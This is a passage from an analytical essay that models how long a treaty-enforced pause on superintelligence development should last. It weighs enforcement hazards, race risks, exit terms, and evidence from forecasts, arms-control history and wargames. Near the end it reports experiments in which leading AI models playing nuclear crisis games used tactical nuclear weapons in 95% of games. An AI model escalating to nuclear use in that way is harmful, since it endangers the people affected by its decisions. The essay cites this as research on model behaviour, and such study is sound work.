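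Suppose the whole danger from covert projects is 0.5% a year. If an analyst enters it only as a yearly hazard, the best pause is 12.6 years and the chance of a good outcome is 87.5%. If the analyst also adds half a percentage point to launch risk for every year of the pause, the model counts the same danger twice, and the best length drops to 6.7 years and the chance of a good outcome to 83%.

To avoid this, analysts can list the ways a covert project could end and enter each one in only one term of the model. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a covert project becomes a serious threat. In two fifths of these cases, inspectors stop it peacefully. In another fifth, an attack on the project starts a war that counts as a catastrophe. In the remaining two fifths, the project launches first, with a three-in-four chance of disaster. The war then adds 0.2% a year to ε, and the unsafe launch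 adds 0.3 percentage points a year to launch risk. The best pause is 12.5 years, almost the same as when the whole 0.5% is entered once as a yearly hazard.

Published estimates of AI risk can contain a similar hidden overlap. McAleese lists war and a hardware overhang among the factors that could increase the risk from AI itself. A forecaster who considered these when estimating p0 may already have included part of the danger that an analyst later adds as ε or k. The only remedy is to check what the forecaster assumed about the world in which the launch happens.

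### Dangers that a race would bring anyway

Enforcement hazard is only the danger that a slowdown adds, so the analyst must also estimate how dangerous the world would be without a slowdown. Researchers disagree about that baseline danger.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge a preventive war over AGI to be unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is more pessimistic. In its simplest model of the US and China, cooperation produces the most growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike to the model makes the rivalry less stable.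 If that is right, some attacks on data centres would happen even without a treaty, and it would be wrong to attribute all of them to a ban.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether going slower would help. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. On this view, a pause would prolong that period and carry a yearly hazard even if nobody cheats, unless inspections remove most of the uncertainty. Miles Brundage argues that the race itself is the danger, because it pushes companies and governments to neglect safety and could lead to violent conflict. Karl Mueller, like Rendall and colleagues, worries that even an unfounded fear of a rival's AI could lead a state to attack first.

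The credit a halt gets for reducing the risk of war also depends on the alternative. Barnett and Scher rate that risk as low under a coordinated halt, medium in a lightly regulated world like today's, and high under a US national project, so a halt gets more credit when the alternative is a national project. They rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium both under a halt and in a world like today's. By their ratings, this risk would add little or nothing to ε unless the treaty made such a regime more likely than the present course does.

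How much an analyst can subtract also depends on whether the pause removes the danger or postpones it. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expects the risk of all-out war to rise whenever AI begins to speed up technological progress sharply, because a state that is falling behind may see no better option than attacking early. Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would reduce this danger, but a temporary pause could make the period afterwards more explosive. A well-timed pause could still help if governments used it to reach a common understanding.

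If a race carries a 5% risk of catastrophic war and the pause removes that risk completely, the ceiling on the shock rises from 17% to about 21%. If the pause halves the risk, the ceiling is about 19%. If the same 5% risk returns when development restarts, it lowers both sides of the comparison equally, and the ceiling stays at 17%.

When enforcement carries a yearly risk, the race's own yearly risk can be subtracted from it only for as long as the race would have lasted. Suppose a treaty takes effect three years before anyone could launch superintelligence, the race would have carried a 1% yearly risk of war during those years, and enforcement carries 1.5%. The treaty adds only 0.5% a year for the first three years. From the fourth year, the race would have been over, so the treaty adds the full 1.5%. Avoiding the race's risk in the first three years is therefore a good reason to start the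 pause, but not to continue it in year ten.

### When nobody knows how large the hazard is

Uncertainty about ε makes little difference if the possible values are close together. If enforcement is equally likely to add no risk or 1% a year, the best fixed length is about 13 years, compared with 12.6 if it certainly adds 0.5%. The best pause is slightly longer under uncertainty because surviving several years of it is weak evidence that enforcement is safe.

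Wider uncertainty has a larger effect. A 10% chance of a 5% annual hazard and a 90% chance of no hazard also average 0.5% a year, but the best fixed length for the pause is then 19 years. If the hazard is 5%, catastrophe will often come early, so ending the pause after 12 years instead of 19 would prevent few catastrophes.

Governments can do better if they learn the size of the hazard and can act on it. In the earlier example, where the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 1%, a government that finds out which it is can pause for 30 years if enforcement is safe and stop after seven if it isn't. This raises the chance of a good outcome from 87.6% to 89.7%. Learning the answer in the seventh year is as good as learning it on the first day, because the pause should last at least seven years in both cases.

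A pause that would otherwise be too dangerous can be worth starting if the government can learn the size of the enforcement risk along the way. Suppose that risk is equally likely to be zero or 5% a year. No pause of fixed length is then better than launching today. But if the government will know after one year which risk it faces, and can end the pause if it is 5%, starting a pause gives an 87% chance of a good outcome, compared with 80% for launching at once. The pause is still worth starting if learning the risk takes up to about six and a half years.

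These gains require a workable way out of the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends. Most of their exit terms cover withdrawal by a single state. Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out when AI development could safely resume, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the four months on how quickly a state outside the agreement could build a large data centre.

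An exit also carries dangers, which the calculation above leaves out. Finke warns that developers who expect a treaty to expire could spend its last months preparing to race, and that interested parties would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. Preparing to race would raise k, so the riskier restart would cancel part of the benefit of being able to stop.

It also assumes that governments can learn the value of ε, which they could not do from years without a catastrophe alone. If a government starts out thinking ε is equally likely to be zero or 1% a year, ten years without a catastrophe would raise its confidence that ε is zero only to about 52%. Near misses are more informative. If a hazard of 1% a year would usually come with a serious crisis every five years, ten years without one would raise that confidence to 88%. A treaty organisation could record false alarms, refused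 inspections and military alerts for this purpose, but somebody would still have to judge how often each kind of crisis ends in disaster.

### What evidence could set the numbers

Forecasts are the most direct source. They can show the form of the hazard as well as its size if forecasters give cumulative risks for several dates. A 5% risk over ten years is consistent with an initial shock of 5%, a constant hazard of about 0.5% a year, or a hazard that rises from zero by 0.1 percentage points a year. These imply risks of 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% over one year, and 5%, 14% and 36% over 30 years. The AI Futures Project gives both five- and ten-year estimates for Plan A, which helps in this way, but they concern the collapse of a deal, not the catastrophes that enforcing it might cause. Nobody has a track record of forecasting either kind of event.

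Arms-control history can show how often agreements fail and what states do next. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists several recent failures besides the end of New START. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, and American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate have not yet succeeded. Finke adds that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty. None of these episodes has led to nuclear war, so they are better evidence for b, the rate at which agreements break down, than for ε. The attacks on Iran show that governments will use force against a programme they want to stop, but they are weak evidence about attacking a state that already has nuclear weapons.

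The record is far too short to estimate the chance of the worst outcome. Even if the yearly chance of nuclear war since 1945 had been 1%, the chance of avoiding one for all 81 years would have been 44%. By the usual 95% standard, the absence of a nuclear war rules out only yearly chances above about 3.7%. It therefore can't distinguish a yearly chance of 0.1% from one of 1%, yet the best pause in the reference calculation is 23 years at 0.1% and 7 years at 1%.

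Analysts can estimate the hazard better by breaking it into how often crises happen, the chance that one leads to war, and the share of the future's value a war would destroy. According to Finke, President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or more. Suppose that enforcing a ban caused one such crisis every 20 years, and that a war would destroy a tenth of the future's value. With Kennedy's one in three, ε would be about 0.17% a year and the best pause about 20 years. If the true chance was one in thirty, ε would be a tenth as large and the best pause more than 28 years. History offers some guidance on how often crises happen, but estimates of the chance that one escalates rest mostly on judgment, even when they come from people who took part in it.

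Wargames can reveal ways an agreement could fail, but they are a poor measure of how often it would. One designer says that AI agreements often break down in play. In one game, players destroyed data centres with conventional missiles, which made Taiwan's chip factories much more important, a consequence a modeller might have missed. But the outcomes depend heavily on the roles the designers assign. A participant reported that humans won easily when a worried and competent US government led the push for a pause, and lost easily in another game when China led it.

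The number of games is also small. RAND reports on four runs of one scenario in its "Day After AGI" series, in which participants play senior US officials responding to an AI crisis. If four runs of a game about enforcing a treaty all ended without war, that would rule out only a frequency of war above about 53%.

Having AI systems play the games solves the problem of numbers, but the systems may not behave as governments would in a real crisis. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes experiments in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading AI models play out nuclear crises against one another. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. No real crisis since 1945 has led to their use, so the 95% figure reflects how these models behave in that game and would be a poor estimate of the chance of escalation to enter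 in an expected-value model.

Wargames are more useful for deciding where a danger belongs in the model. If human players repeatedly come close to war during the first search for hidden chips and then settle down, that supports modeling the danger as a one-time shock. If the crises come later, as warning times shrink, a rising hazard fits better. Four games could suggest such a pattern, but they can't establish the probability of war.
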